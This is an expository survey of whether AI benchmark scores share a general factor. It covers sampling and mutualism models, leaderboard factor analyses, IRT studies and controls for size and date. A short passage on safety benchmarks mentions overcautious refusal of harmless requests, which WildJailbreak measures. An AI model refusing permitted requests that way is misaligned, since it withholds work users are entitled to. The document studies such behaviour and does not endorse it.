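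Thomson used dice to show that test scores can appear to share a general factor when none exists. Each of ten "tests" was the total of a particular set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. On Spearman's criterion, a value near 1 indicated a general factor, and the dice averaged 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to tell this arrangement from one with a real general factor. He concluded that general ability might well exist, but that Spearman's calculations couldn't show it.

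Thomson had designed that arrangement by hand. In his later work, each test draws its components at random, which leads to a simple formula. Suppose AI models differ in N independent skills, each with a variance of 1, and a benchmark score is the sum of the skills the benchmark uses. One benchmark uses each skill with probability p, and another uses each with probability q.

1. The first benchmark uses about pN skills, so its scores have a variance of pN. The second has a variance of qN.
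2. On average, the two benchmarks have pqN skills in common.
3. Only the common skills make the two scores vary together, so the covariance is pqN.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations: pqN/√(pN × qN) = √(pq).

Since √(pq) equals √p × √q, every correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each benchmark. This is exactly the pattern that a single factor with loadings √p and √q would produce. For four invented benchmarks and 1,000 skills, the expected figures are:

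| Benchmark | Skills used | Loading | Correlation with science | Correlation with mathematics | Correlation with coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 640 | 0.8 | | | |
| Mathematics | 490 | 0.7 | 0.56 | | |
| Coding | 360 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Reading | 250 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Science and mathematics have about 314 skills in common, so their correlation is 314/√(640 × 490), or 0.56. The match with a single factor is exact only on average, because the actual overlap depends on chance. Chance typically moves this correlation by about 0.01 with 1,000 skills, but would move it by about 0.1 with 20. Carnegie Mellon University's 2009 lecture notes, *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis*, derive the same pattern with random noise added to every score.

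A general factor can appear even if almost no skill is common to all the benchmarks. If ten benchmarks each used a random half of the 1,000 skills, only about one skill would be common to all ten. The benchmarks would still correlate at 0.5, and the first principal component would capture 55 percent of the variance.

The factor in this model measures the total of all N skills. A benchmark's correlation with that total is pN/√(pN × N), or √p, which equals its loading. Once the total is known, the benchmarks no longer correlate with one another. But two AI models with the same total can have quite different skills, and nothing inside either of them corresponds to the total.

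For AI models, the components could also be bodies of training data, such as Python code, statistics textbooks and legal judgments, with each value measuring how much a model learned from one of them. A coding task might require some algebra, some knowledge of file formats and the ability to read instructions in English, so benchmarks would overlap. The general factor would then be the total amount of useful material the model had learned.

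#### How much overlap AI models would need

Each loading is √p, so the share of variance the factor explains equals the average share of the skills that a benchmark uses. The 66 percent that Ilić and Gignac report would mean that a typical test uses about two thirds of all the skills in the model. The MMLU marketing test, which has a loading of 0.98 in Ilić's preprint, would have to use 96 percent of them. That is hard to believe of a multiple-choice test on one subject if the skills are separate.

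Psychologists have raised similar objections about people. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that critics of Thomson pointed out that some very narrow tests depend strongly on g. They also noted that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the others, whereas overlapping samples should lead to general impairment.

Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's components are just general ability cut into pieces, because any of them could contribute to any test. This criticism is fair as long as the components are unspecified, but if they are particular skills, the two theories make different predictions. Extra training on French legal vocabulary should improve only the benchmarks that use it, while a gain in general ability should improve all of them. Tredoux also objects that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, since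 the shares p and q are properties of the tests and Thomson never explained why some tests use more components than others.

Correlations can't distinguish the two theories. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits a modern version of Thomson's model, concludes that the model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's but implies a radically different account of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the scores themselves. With one factor and no noise, AI models' scores on ten benchmarks would all lie along a single line, whereas thousands of separate skills would scatter them in every direction. This would be easier to test with AI models than with people, because researchers can reduce the noise by running thousands of tasks. Scattered scores would count against the reproduction claim, but they wouldn't prove Thomson right, since Spearman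 also allowed for an ability specific to each test.

### Mutualism and process overlap

Mutualism can produce a general factor even if no two tests use the same skill. In van der Maas and colleagues' growth equations, each ability x_i grows towards a ceiling K_i, which every other ability raises a little. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, where M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 abilities whose ceilings were unrelated, and set every M_ij to 0.05. The adult abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Each ability ends up proportional to its own ceiling plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 ceilings, and that sum acts as the general factor. Unlike sampling, mutualism predicts that the correlations would remain with purer tests, because the abilities themselves have become correlated. It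 also predicts that the abilities start out uncorrelated, so a strong general factor in infancy would be evidence against it. In AI models, the equivalent prediction is that skills become more correlated as training proceeds. Practising one skill should also help the others, but less than it helps the skill itself. In the simulation, raising one ceiling by 1 point eventually adds 1.14 points to that ability and 0.19 to each of the others.

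Process overlap theory develops Thomson's idea by replacing his anonymous components with specific psychological processes. Conway and colleagues propose that several processes for controlling attention each contribute to many test items, but that no process contributes to all of them. In their formula, an item may require processes from several domains, such as attention and spatial thinking, and the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of succeeding in each domain. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but not across domains. If a person has a 90 percent chance of meeting an item's attention demands and a 30 percent chance of meeting its spatial demands, the chance of a correct answer is 27 percent, and perfect attention would raise it only to 30 percent. Kovacs and Conway report that data simulated in this way, without any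 unitary ability, fit a statistical model with a general factor. In *What Is IQ?*, they therefore treat IQ as an index calculated from several abilities. Their theory predicts that domains share more variance among people of low ability, for whom attention more often limits performance. If AI models have similar bottlenecks, perhaps in following instructions or keeping track of long texts, the general factor should weaken as developers remove them.

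### Deep and contingent worlds

These theories concern how a mind works, but developers could also cause the correlations. They would in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers pay for each ability separately, but not in its "deep" world, where a single ability governs everything.

AI research has produced both specialised and more general systems. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

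Benchmark scores can follow the same equation whether or not they reflect a common ability. If a common ability determines the scores, then, leaving noise aside, an AI model's score on a benchmark is the benchmark's loading times the model's ability. Suppose instead that each score is proportional to what the developer spent on that subject, and that all developers divide their budgets in the same way. Each score is then proportional to the subject's share of the budget times the total budget. The share takes the place of the loading and the total budget takes the place of the ability, so a factor analysis would give the same result in either case.

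Two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if they have no skills in common and the individual skills correlate only weakly. Suppose each benchmark's score is the sum of 100 different skills, each with a variance of 1, and any two skills correlate at 0.05 because developers with more money tend to do slightly better at everything. Each total then has a variance of 100 + (100 × 99 × 0.05) = 595, and the covariance between the totals is 100 × 100 × 0.05 = 500. The benchmarks therefore correlate at 500/595, or 0.84. Slight correlations between skills also remove the main difficulty with applying Thomson's model to AI models, which is that the benchmarks would otherwise need an implausibly large overlap.

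Benchmark scores could correlate because of a common cause that is not an ability of the AI models. Krakauer suggests that the correlations may come from overlapping training data or from the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. But a design or text collection that every model shares equally can't explain why some models do better than others. Differences in size, amount of training data or release date could, and researchers can measure how much of the factor these differences account for.

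Epoch AI considers developers' spending on specialised data stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude models' uneven profile. Developers buy or build many practice environments for particular industries, in which AI models learn by trial and error. This spending would be strange if a single ability governed everything. But Epoch AI acknowledges that practice in those environments might also improve performance on other tasks, which would make the spending compatible with a deep world.

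### A changing population and a narrow set of tests

Another objection is that AI models and their benchmarks don't meet the conditions that make factor analysis work for people. The ADeLe Team, which defines 18 abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores, names two such conditions.

The first is a stable population. Factor analysis detects only abilities in which test-takers differ, so it misses any ability that all or none of them have. Suppose each AI model either has an ability or lacks it. If half the models have it, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 98 percent or only 2 percent have it, the variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. An ability such as writing grammatical English could therefore have produced a strong factor among the AI models of 2019 and none today, even though models now write better. The human population changes slowly enough for psychologists to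 ignore this problem, but a new generation of AI models arrives every few months.

A changing population of AI models can also create a factor, as in the earlier example of models from 2023 and 2025. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes cite a proof that any set of averages and correlations produced by one factor could equally come from two clusters of test-takers. If two equally large generations are three standard deviations apart on every benchmark, the benchmarks correlate at 0.69 across both generations combined, even if they are uncorrelated within each one. A model's factor value then shows only which generation it belongs to.

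The second condition is a diverse set of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling test batteries that cover most of human ability, and AI models may need different ones. A narrow battery makes a single factor more likely to appear because similar tests correlate strongly. Ilić's first battery was narrow, with almost all of its tests drawn from MMLU.

ADeLe Team attributes the conflicting results of earlier studies to both problems. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić one and Epoch AI two. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them, and Epoch AI's second component was only borderline. ADeLe Team also describes Epoch AI's benchmarks as mostly reasoning and mathematics, although they included office work, computer use and video.

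The group also argues that AI models can't have just one to three abilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on similar ones. That is true if the factors must reproduce every result. But a factor that explains 80 percent of the variance leaves 20 percent for jaggedness, so the argument doesn't affect the summary claim.

The objection about populations is harder to answer because it applies however many factors an analysis finds. A factor analysis shows how a particular set of AI models differed on a particular set of benchmarks, so it can't show how many abilities any one model has.

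### Why the factor keeps coming back

The general factor has appeared in nearly every study, and a sceptic has to explain why. If it were only an accident of which benchmarks and AI models researchers chose, it should appear with some choices and not with others.

Krakauer's results on persistence are mixed. When Krakauer added AI models to a four-benchmark table in order of release, the first component never turned by more than 0.57 degrees. On five benchmarks, the largest turn was 6.4 degrees, with the addition of DeepSeek V3. This stability is less impressive than it sounds, because each table contained almost the same AI models as the one before, and because the first component's weights must be nearly equal when all the correlations are high.

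Analysing each period separately is a better test. On the four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 percent of the variance among eight AI models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the following six months, and 64 percent among four later ones. The factor appeared in each period but weakened, which would happen if developers had begun to specialise or if a bottleneck had disappeared. But with only four AI models, the first component would capture at least a third of the variance in any data, so the last figure means little.

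Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and looked for specialisation in the remainders. The correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But removing a component that weights the benchmarks nearly equally leaves each AI model with remainders that add up to about zero. With five benchmarks, the correlations between these remainders must average around −0.25, whatever the AI models can do.

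The correlations between particular pairs of benchmarks are more informative. After Krakauer removed the first component, computed separately for each period, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.92 in the first period but at only 0.13 in the next. The smaller factors thus seem less stable than the general one, which gives some support to the view that the general factor is special.

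The factor's persistence across batteries shows that AI models differ in some respect that affects many kinds of benchmark, but the rival explanations predict this too. In Thomson's model, two batteries that draw on the same 1,000 skills both measure the total of those skills. If each battery had five benchmarks and each benchmark used half the skills, the two total scores would correlate at 0.83, even if the batteries had no benchmark in common. If the factor instead exists because developers pay to improve every skill at once, it will recur for as long as they keep doing so.

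A single common ability should raise performance even on skills that no developer has worked on, whereas separate investments in individual skills should not. Epoch AI therefore proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and whose tasks have not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for an AI model. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best AI models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known unusual benchmarks would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

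## Whether one factor reproduces individual passes and failures

Most studies that find a single factor analyse average scores, and averaging makes one factor seem to explain more than it does. Two AI models that each pass half of a benchmark's tasks get the same score, even if each passes the tasks that the other fails. A pass/fail table shows this difference, so it allows a stricter test of the claim that anything one factor doesn't explain is due to chance.

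### What averaging removes

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Each depends on general ability and on one of 20 narrow skills, such as converting units or reading a bar chart, and five tasks need each skill. In the continuous quantity that tetrachoric correlation assumes behind each result, let general ability account for 25 percent of the variance, the narrow skill for another 25 percent and chance for the rest. Adding up all 100 tasks gives:

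| Source | Share of variance in one task | Contribution to the variance of the total | Share of variance in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 25% | (100 × 0.5)² = 2,500 | 93% |
| Narrow skills | 25% | 20 × (5 × 0.5)² = 125 | 5% |
| Chance | 50% | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 2% |

General ability and the narrow skill matter equally on a single task, but general ability matters 20 times as much for the total score because the 20 narrow skills largely cancel out.

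Two benchmarks of this kind would correlate at 0.93 even if they had no narrow skill in common, so a table of benchmark scores would look almost perfectly one-dimensional. But one factor couldn't reproduce all the correlations between individual tasks, which would be 0.50 for two tasks that need the same narrow skill and 0.25 for any other two.

Averaging results across tasks removes the evidence on whether one number is enough to predict which tasks an AI model will pass. This does not matter if a researcher only wants to know which model is better overall.

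### Six structures for six benchmarks

The comparison of six factor structures by Hardy and colleagues used the pass/fail table of the Open LLM Leaderboard. By March 2025, the table held nearly 88 million results from 4,287 AI models on 20,743 tasks. The tasks came from six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects)
- BBH (23 kinds of difficult reasoning problem)
- GPQA (graduate-level science)
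- MuSR (reasoning that combines several pieces of information)
- MATH Level 5 (difficult high-school mathematics)
- IFEval (following instructions that a program can check)

Fitting all the tasks at once would have taken too much computation, so the researchers drew a small random set of tasks from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times. A result that depended on a few unusual tasks would not have appeared consistently across the samples.

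#### Predicting hidden results

On held-out results, the bifactor model had an AUC of 0.95 and a single general factor had an AUC of 0.90, so the bifactor model ranked a random pass below a random failure half as often. The one-factor AUC varies from 0.87 to 0.92 depending on how Hardy and colleagues combine the redraws, but it is always about 0.04 or 0.05 below the bifactor AUC. Part of every AUC comes from differences in task difficulty. For instance, AI models passed 49 percent of BBH tasks on average, but only 12 percent of MATH Level 5 tasks.

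Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached an AUC of 0.95, although they leave out every connection between benchmarks. They can do so because an AI model's other results on the same benchmark show how good it is at that kind of task. The high AUC therefore means that an AI model has strengths on particular benchmarks that its general level doesn't show, not that mathematics and general knowledge are unrelated.

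#### Reproducing the correlations

The unrelated factors do much worse at reproducing the correlations between tasks. The results that Hardy and colleagues got with true and with shuffled benchmark labels show how much of each structure's fit depends on the real benchmarks (a lower RMSEA and a higher CFI mean a better fit):

| Structure | RMSEA, true labels | RMSEA, shuffled | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled |
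|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One general factor | 0.059 | same | 0.76 | same |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

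The single factor doesn't use the labels, so shuffling them doesn't change it. Its RMSEA of 0.059 just meets the usual maximum of 0.06, so a researcher who looked only at that index could have accepted it. Its CFI of 0.76 is far below the usual minimum of 0.95, as is the CFI of every other structure. Those limits come from studies with far fewer test-takers and tasks, so the differences between structures are more informative than their failure to meet the limits.

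With benchmark labels shuffled across tasks, the bifactor model's RMSEA is almost the same as the single-factor model's, so its advantage on that index comes almost entirely from the real grouping of tasks into benchmarks. On CFI, a little under half of its advantage remains after shuffling and must come from its greater flexibility. The most flexible model fits better with shuffled labels than the plain bifactor model does with the true ones, which helps explain why the most flexible model predicts held-out results so poorly.

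These results explain why Hardy and colleagues find a strong general factor but reject the idea that it is the only one. A structure without a general factor can't explain why tasks in different benchmarks correlate, and one without benchmark factors makes about twice as many errors in ranking passes above failures. In every redraw, a statistical test also favoured the bifactor model over each simpler structure. But with thousands of AI models, such tests detect even trivial differences, so the improvement in prediction is better evidence that the extra factors matter.

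#### What each benchmark adds

Some benchmarks measure much more than general ability, while others add little. One indication is reliability, the share of the variation in estimated factor values that reflects real differences between AI models rather than noise:

| Benchmark | Reliability of its factor, with no general factor | Reliability of its factor in the bifactor model |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
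| MATH Level 5 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |

After accounting for the general factor, the factors for instruction following and mathematics still distinguish AI models fairly well. Those for MMLU-Pro and BBH mostly don't, so these benchmarks largely measure what all six have in common. GPQA's factor is unreliable in both versions, probably because the average score was 30 percent and guessing would give about 25 percent. All the values would be higher with more tasks per redraw.

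If the bifactor model is right, tasks within a benchmark vary in how much they depend on general ability and how much on the benchmark's own factor. Hardy and colleagues point out that two AI models could therefore have identical scores on all six benchmarks but different abilities.

The strength of the general factor is less certain than its existence. In human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors and to attribute to them correlations with other causes. Nobody has established whether they do the same with data from AI models. The leaderboard also covered only openly available AI models, which were not representative of language models as a whole even in early 2025.

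### Good fit and good recovery

In *Refactor Analysis*, Hardy objects to judging a factor by correlations. The objection rests on 200 data sets from the Item Response Warehouse, a public collection of responses to individual test items. For each data set, Hardy compared explained common variance with the share of variance in the original 0s and 1s that one factor could recover. Hardy first rescaled the reconstruction with the best-fitting curve that never falls, to avoid penalising a factor for a curved relation between ability and results.

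In 1,000 data sets simulated from a single factor, higher explained common variance was associated with better recovery of individual passes and failures. In the 200 real data sets, this association was weak. When Hardy hid blocks of rows and columns together, the traditional measures had no significant association with recovery.

One factor can reproduce the correlations between tasks exactly and still predict individual passes and failures badly. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.4 on one factor, and nothing else connects the tasks. Every correlation between tasks is then 0.16, and the factor explains 100 percent of the common variance. But it accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in the underlying quantity that determines each pass or failure.

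The reproduction claim is still true in this example because the other 84 percent is chance. Poor recovery therefore doesn't prove that a second ability exists. A better test is whether adding factors improves predictions of hidden results, as adding the benchmark factors did on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hardy's finding is a warning about how researchers judge factors in general, not just for AI models.

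### Links that the factors leave behind

Tasks can violate local independence when they share a requirement unrelated to general ability. Suppose two tasks both require the answer in a particular format, and each has a loading of 0.7 on general ability and 0.4 on a separate tendency to follow formats. The tasks then correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and general ability explains 0.49 of that. The remaining 0.16 arises because an AI model that ignores the format fails both tasks, even if it has worked out both answers.

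Hardy and colleagues used modification indices to look for links between tasks that the factors don't account for. The index for each pair of tasks measures how much the fit would improve if the model allowed that pair an extra correlation. A second calculation estimates the size of that correlation, which is positive if the factors predict too weak a link between the tasks and negative if they predict too strong a link. Averaging over many redraws let them distinguish persistent patterns from quirks of particular tasks.

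All six structures left some links between tasks unexplained, including links between tasks from different benchmarks. Overall, the structures underestimated how strongly the benchmarks are related, so something besides the factors in the bifactor model connects tasks from different benchmarks.

The clearest error in the other direction was that the structures predicted stronger links between MuSR and IFEval than the data contained. Training for chat may explain this, because AI models set up for chat had much higher values on the IFEval factor and lower values on the MuSR factor, after the researchers allowed for size and other recorded differences. But the estimate for MuSR varied a lot between redraws, and the data are observational, so it isn't certain that learning to follow instructions harms the kind of reasoning MuSR tests.

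A large modification index for a link between two tasks could have any of several causes. The tasks could be near-duplicates, reward the same habit (such as favouring a certain answer option), or depend on an ability that the structure omits. All of these violate local independence, but only the last is evidence for another ability.

Correlations between results that the general factor doesn't explain also make estimates of ability look more precise than they are, because the fitting procedure treats each result as independent evidence. If a benchmark contained ten near-copies of each question, the calculated margin of error would be about a third of the true one, since √10 is about 3.2.

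### Safety as a second dimension

The number of dimensions also depends on which tasks are in the table. *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, fits a multidimensional version of item response theory to the results of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning, and the other ten test whether models behave safely. In this version of the theory, each question has a separate discrimination for each dimension.

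The procedure did not use any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis. This shows that the result is stable, but it does not show how much worse a single dimension would have predicted the answers.

The second dimension is poor evidence for a second ability, because safety benchmarks largely measure which requests an AI model will carry out. HarmBench, for example, includes a request for a phishing email to steal banking details, and a very capable model may write it or refuse, depending on its training. The reasoning benchmarks, which include MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and BBH, mostly fell on one dimension. This fits a general ability, but the ten safety benchmarks in the table could easily have hidden smaller differences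 between mathematics and science.

A benchmark's average can hide what its individual questions measure. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that an overcautious AI model might refuse. Performance on the harmful requests depended more on the safety dimension, while performance on the harmless ones depended more on general reasoning. BBQ is meant to detect social stereotypes, but its questions mostly measured general reasoning, so a low score may reflect poor reading rather than prejudice. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the AI model has to keep track of who did what.

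WMDP is an exception to the positive manifold, the tendency of test scores to correlate positively. It tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2 counts it as a success if a model refuses to give the information or doesn't have it. Models that reason better therefore got lower scores. Reversing the scoring would make the correlation positive, so whether all tests correlate positively depends partly on what their designers count as a pass.

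### One scale for each benchmark

A single dimension may be enough within one benchmark even if it isn't enough across several. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) sought to track AI models during training with little compute by giving each model the tasks that are most informative at its current level. This required knowing the difficulty and discrimination of every task, which they estimated from the results of 102 AI models on the six benchmarks of an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

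The study used a separate one-ability scale for each of the six benchmarks. This gave better results than either a single scale for all six or statistical models with several abilities.

We would expect the common scale to perform this poorly if AI models have strengths specific to particular benchmarks. A common scale can also hide a decline on one benchmark. One of the six benchmarks was TruthfulQA, and a model that became less truthful while improving on the other five could still move up the scale.

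The statistical models with several abilities performed poorly, but this is weaker evidence that each benchmark measures only one ability. Each additional ability adds another discrimination parameter for each task, and 102 AI models may be too few to estimate so many parameters. Hofmann and colleagues were studying the initial stage of training, so they also left out AI models with further training, such as training for chat. This removed a difference that may separate instruction following from other skills.

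With 50 tasks per benchmark, the separate scales predicted an AI model's rank on a related benchmark to within 8.8 places on average, compared with 15.2 for an earlier method. The single ability each scale measures therefore carries over to similar benchmarks, such as from one test of common sense to another.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) suggests why one ability might be enough to explain AI models' results, even though people seem to have several. Large language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text, and how well they learn this may outweigh everything else. If so, a model that passes one sound task should be more likely to pass any other, and tasks that break this pattern may be faulty.

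The three researchers used this idea to find faulty tasks in two mathematics benchmarks and part of MMLU. Reviewers had already identified some of these tasks, and the researchers' measure found them as well as or better than a wide range of established methods. A wrong answer key is the clearest case, because it marks correct answers as failures and can make a task correlate negatively with the rest. Some departures from a single factor therefore come from mistakes in the benchmark rather than a second ability.

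### Tasks with many steps

In agentic tasks, an AI model uses tools and takes many steps, for example to repair a program. These tasks are expensive to run, with a single evaluation on SWE-bench Verified costing about $350 to $500, so their pass/fail tables tend to have many gaps.

#### Stable estimates from sparse tables

Liu and colleagues randomly deleted results from their *BRIDGE* table, which was 51 percent full, and the estimates changed little. With only 20 percent of the cells left, the rank correlation with estimates from the fit to all the results was 0.987 for abilities and 0.961 for task difficulties.

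This shows that the estimates are stable, but a table produced by two abilities could pass the same check. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, half coding and half office work, and the two skills are unrelated. Across AI models, pass rates on each half have a standard deviation of 20 points. A one-ability fit would score each model at roughly its average over both halves. If we kept only a random 200 of each model's 1,000 results, the new averages would still correlate with the old ones at about 0.98. Random deletion barely changes the mix of tasks, so the averages stay stable even though they combine two unrelated skills.

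Liu and colleagues found a link between a task's difficulty and the time people need for it, but this doesn't settle the question either. On the tasks they used for calibration, difficulty accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that time (R² = 0.81). Tasks that took people longer thus tended to be harder for AI models, but this doesn't show how many abilities the tasks require. Long coding tasks and long office tasks could both be hard for AI models even if the two skills were unrelated.

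Part of their table violates local independence by design. They split each of 38 machine-learning competitions into three separate tasks: making a valid submission, scoring above the median and winning a medal. An AI model can't win a medal without a valid submission, so the three results are linked at every level of ability.

A disagreement between two rankings weakly suggests that benchmark results depend on more than one ability. The *BRIDGE* scale places Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's version ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. If one ability explained all the results apart from noise, changing the benchmarks should affect a ranking's precision but not favour a particular model. Two closely matched models can also swap places by chance, but the disagreement fits Epoch AI's finding that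 Claude models are better at long computer tasks than their general level suggests.

#### One ability across coding benchmarks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted an even simpler model, with the same discrimination for every task, to four agentic coding benchmarks. An AI model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and instructions, for such tasks, so they estimated one ability for each AI model and one for each scaffold, and added them together.

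Their tests show how much ability adds to difficulty alone. They hid all the results of some combinations of AI model and scaffold, and predicted them from how the same AI models and scaffolds had performed in other combinations:

| Benchmark | AUC from each task's pass rate alone | AUC with estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

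Giving each combination of AI model and scaffold a single ability clearly improves the predictions. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, letting AI models differ in how much they gain from a good scaffold did not improve the predictions further.

Putting all four benchmarks on a common scale also lowered the AUC only slightly. It was 0.913 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, and 0.912 on GSO, where the task is to make programs run faster, compared with 0.918 and 0.916 when each benchmark had its own scale. All four AUCs come from fits that included the results being predicted, so they measure how well one ability describes existing results rather than how well it predicts new ones.

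This is some evidence for a single ability across agentic coding tasks, although a common scale fit the more varied benchmarks poorly. But many of the AI models and scaffolds have results for only one of the four benchmarks, so their estimated abilities had to fit only that one. A common scale may therefore appear to fit better than it would with fewer missing results.

Predictions became much worse when Ge and colleagues hid an entire benchmark. The best AUC was 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. With no results from the hidden benchmark, they also had to estimate each task's difficulty from material such as its description, tests and solution. Errors in those estimates would lower the AUC even if performance on every benchmark depended on the same ability, so the drop doesn't show that the hidden benchmarks depend on a different one.

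#### What a direct test would need

Both *BRIDGE* and *Agent Psychometrics* assume a single ability. A direct test would check whether two abilities predict hidden results better than one, but a second ability is hard to detect when many results are missing. All of an AI model's results can be used to estimate a single ability, but a correlation between two tasks that this ability doesn't explain can be measured only from AI models that attempted both. If 50 AI models each attempted a random 20 percent of the tasks, any two tasks would have only two AI models in common on average. If each attempted 51 percent, the average would be 13. A table can therefore have enough results to rank AI models reliably but too few to show whether they differ in more than one ability.

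## Whether the factor survives controls for size, date and family

Large leaderboards mix small AI models with large ones, old with new, and originals with near-copies. This mix can make benchmark scores correlate even if the benchmarks don't measure a common ability. Several researchers have therefore tried to control for size, release date and family to see how much of the general factor remains.

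### How pooling creates correlation

Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of old and new AI models. Within each group, scores on different tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but the new models average d standard deviations higher on every test. The overall average on each test is then d/2 from each group's average.

1. Each test has a variance of 1 within the groups, and the gap between the groups adds (d/2)². The total is 1 + d²/4.
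2. Within the groups, two tests have no covariance. The gap moves both tests by d/2 in the same direction, so it gives them a covariance of d²/4.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance: (d²/4)/(1 + d²/4).

This gives a correlation of 0.20 for d = 1, 0.50 for d = 2 and 0.69 for d = 3. With twelve tests and d = 3, the first principal component would capture 72 percent of the variance, even though no two tests correlate within either generation. If the tests already correlate at r within each generation, pooling raises the correlation to (r + d²/4)/(1 + d²/4), so 0.40 becomes 0.70 when d = 2.

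A gradual trend can also make benchmarks correlate. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with release date and nothing else connects them, their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Researchers can remove the trend by predicting each score from the release date and analysing the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If the two benchmarks originally correlated at 0.80, their residuals would correlate at (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.44. The same calculation works for size. Epoch AI says pooling helps explain FrontierMath's high correlations with other benchmarks, even though current AI models differ on it.

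### Size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, has the largest sample of any study here that controls for model size. It covers 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The scores come from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), such as parsing logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

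For each subtask, the thesis fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the score from guessing and rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. Model size explained 12 to 52 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62 to 49 percent of the total variance.

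So most of the positive manifold remained, though a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated. Size alone could hardly have produced the original correlations, which averaged 0.64. If size were the only connection between two subtasks and explained 52 percent of the variation in each, they would correlate at about 0.52, and less if it explained a smaller share.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, because two AI models with 7 billion parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text. Controlling for parameter count therefore leaves much of the effect of training data and computing power in place, and that effect could account for some of the remaining correlation.

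#### Is the general factor a proxy for scale?

The thesis goes further and concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for scale. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one factor that accounted for 72 percent of the common variance. The thesis then proposed a statistical model that uses logits instead of raw scores and lets size influence the factors. In this model, the dominant factor was replaced by two factors of similar strength and a smaller third one.

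But the proposed model changed two things at once, and the thesis also reports what happens with logits alone:

| Scores | Size included? | Common variance of the largest factors | Share of each factor's variation that size explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Logits | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Logits | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The split into 41, 37 and 14 percent appears before size enters the model, so controlling for size can't have caused it. The new factors are also about as closely related to size as the old one was. If a relation of 47 percent is enough to make the old dominant factor a proxy for scale, then the new factor with a relation of 55 percent is also a proxy for scale.

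*One Capability or Many?* at first attributed the fall from 72 to 41 percent to removing size, used the fall to set a threshold for a new study, and later corrected the interpretation.

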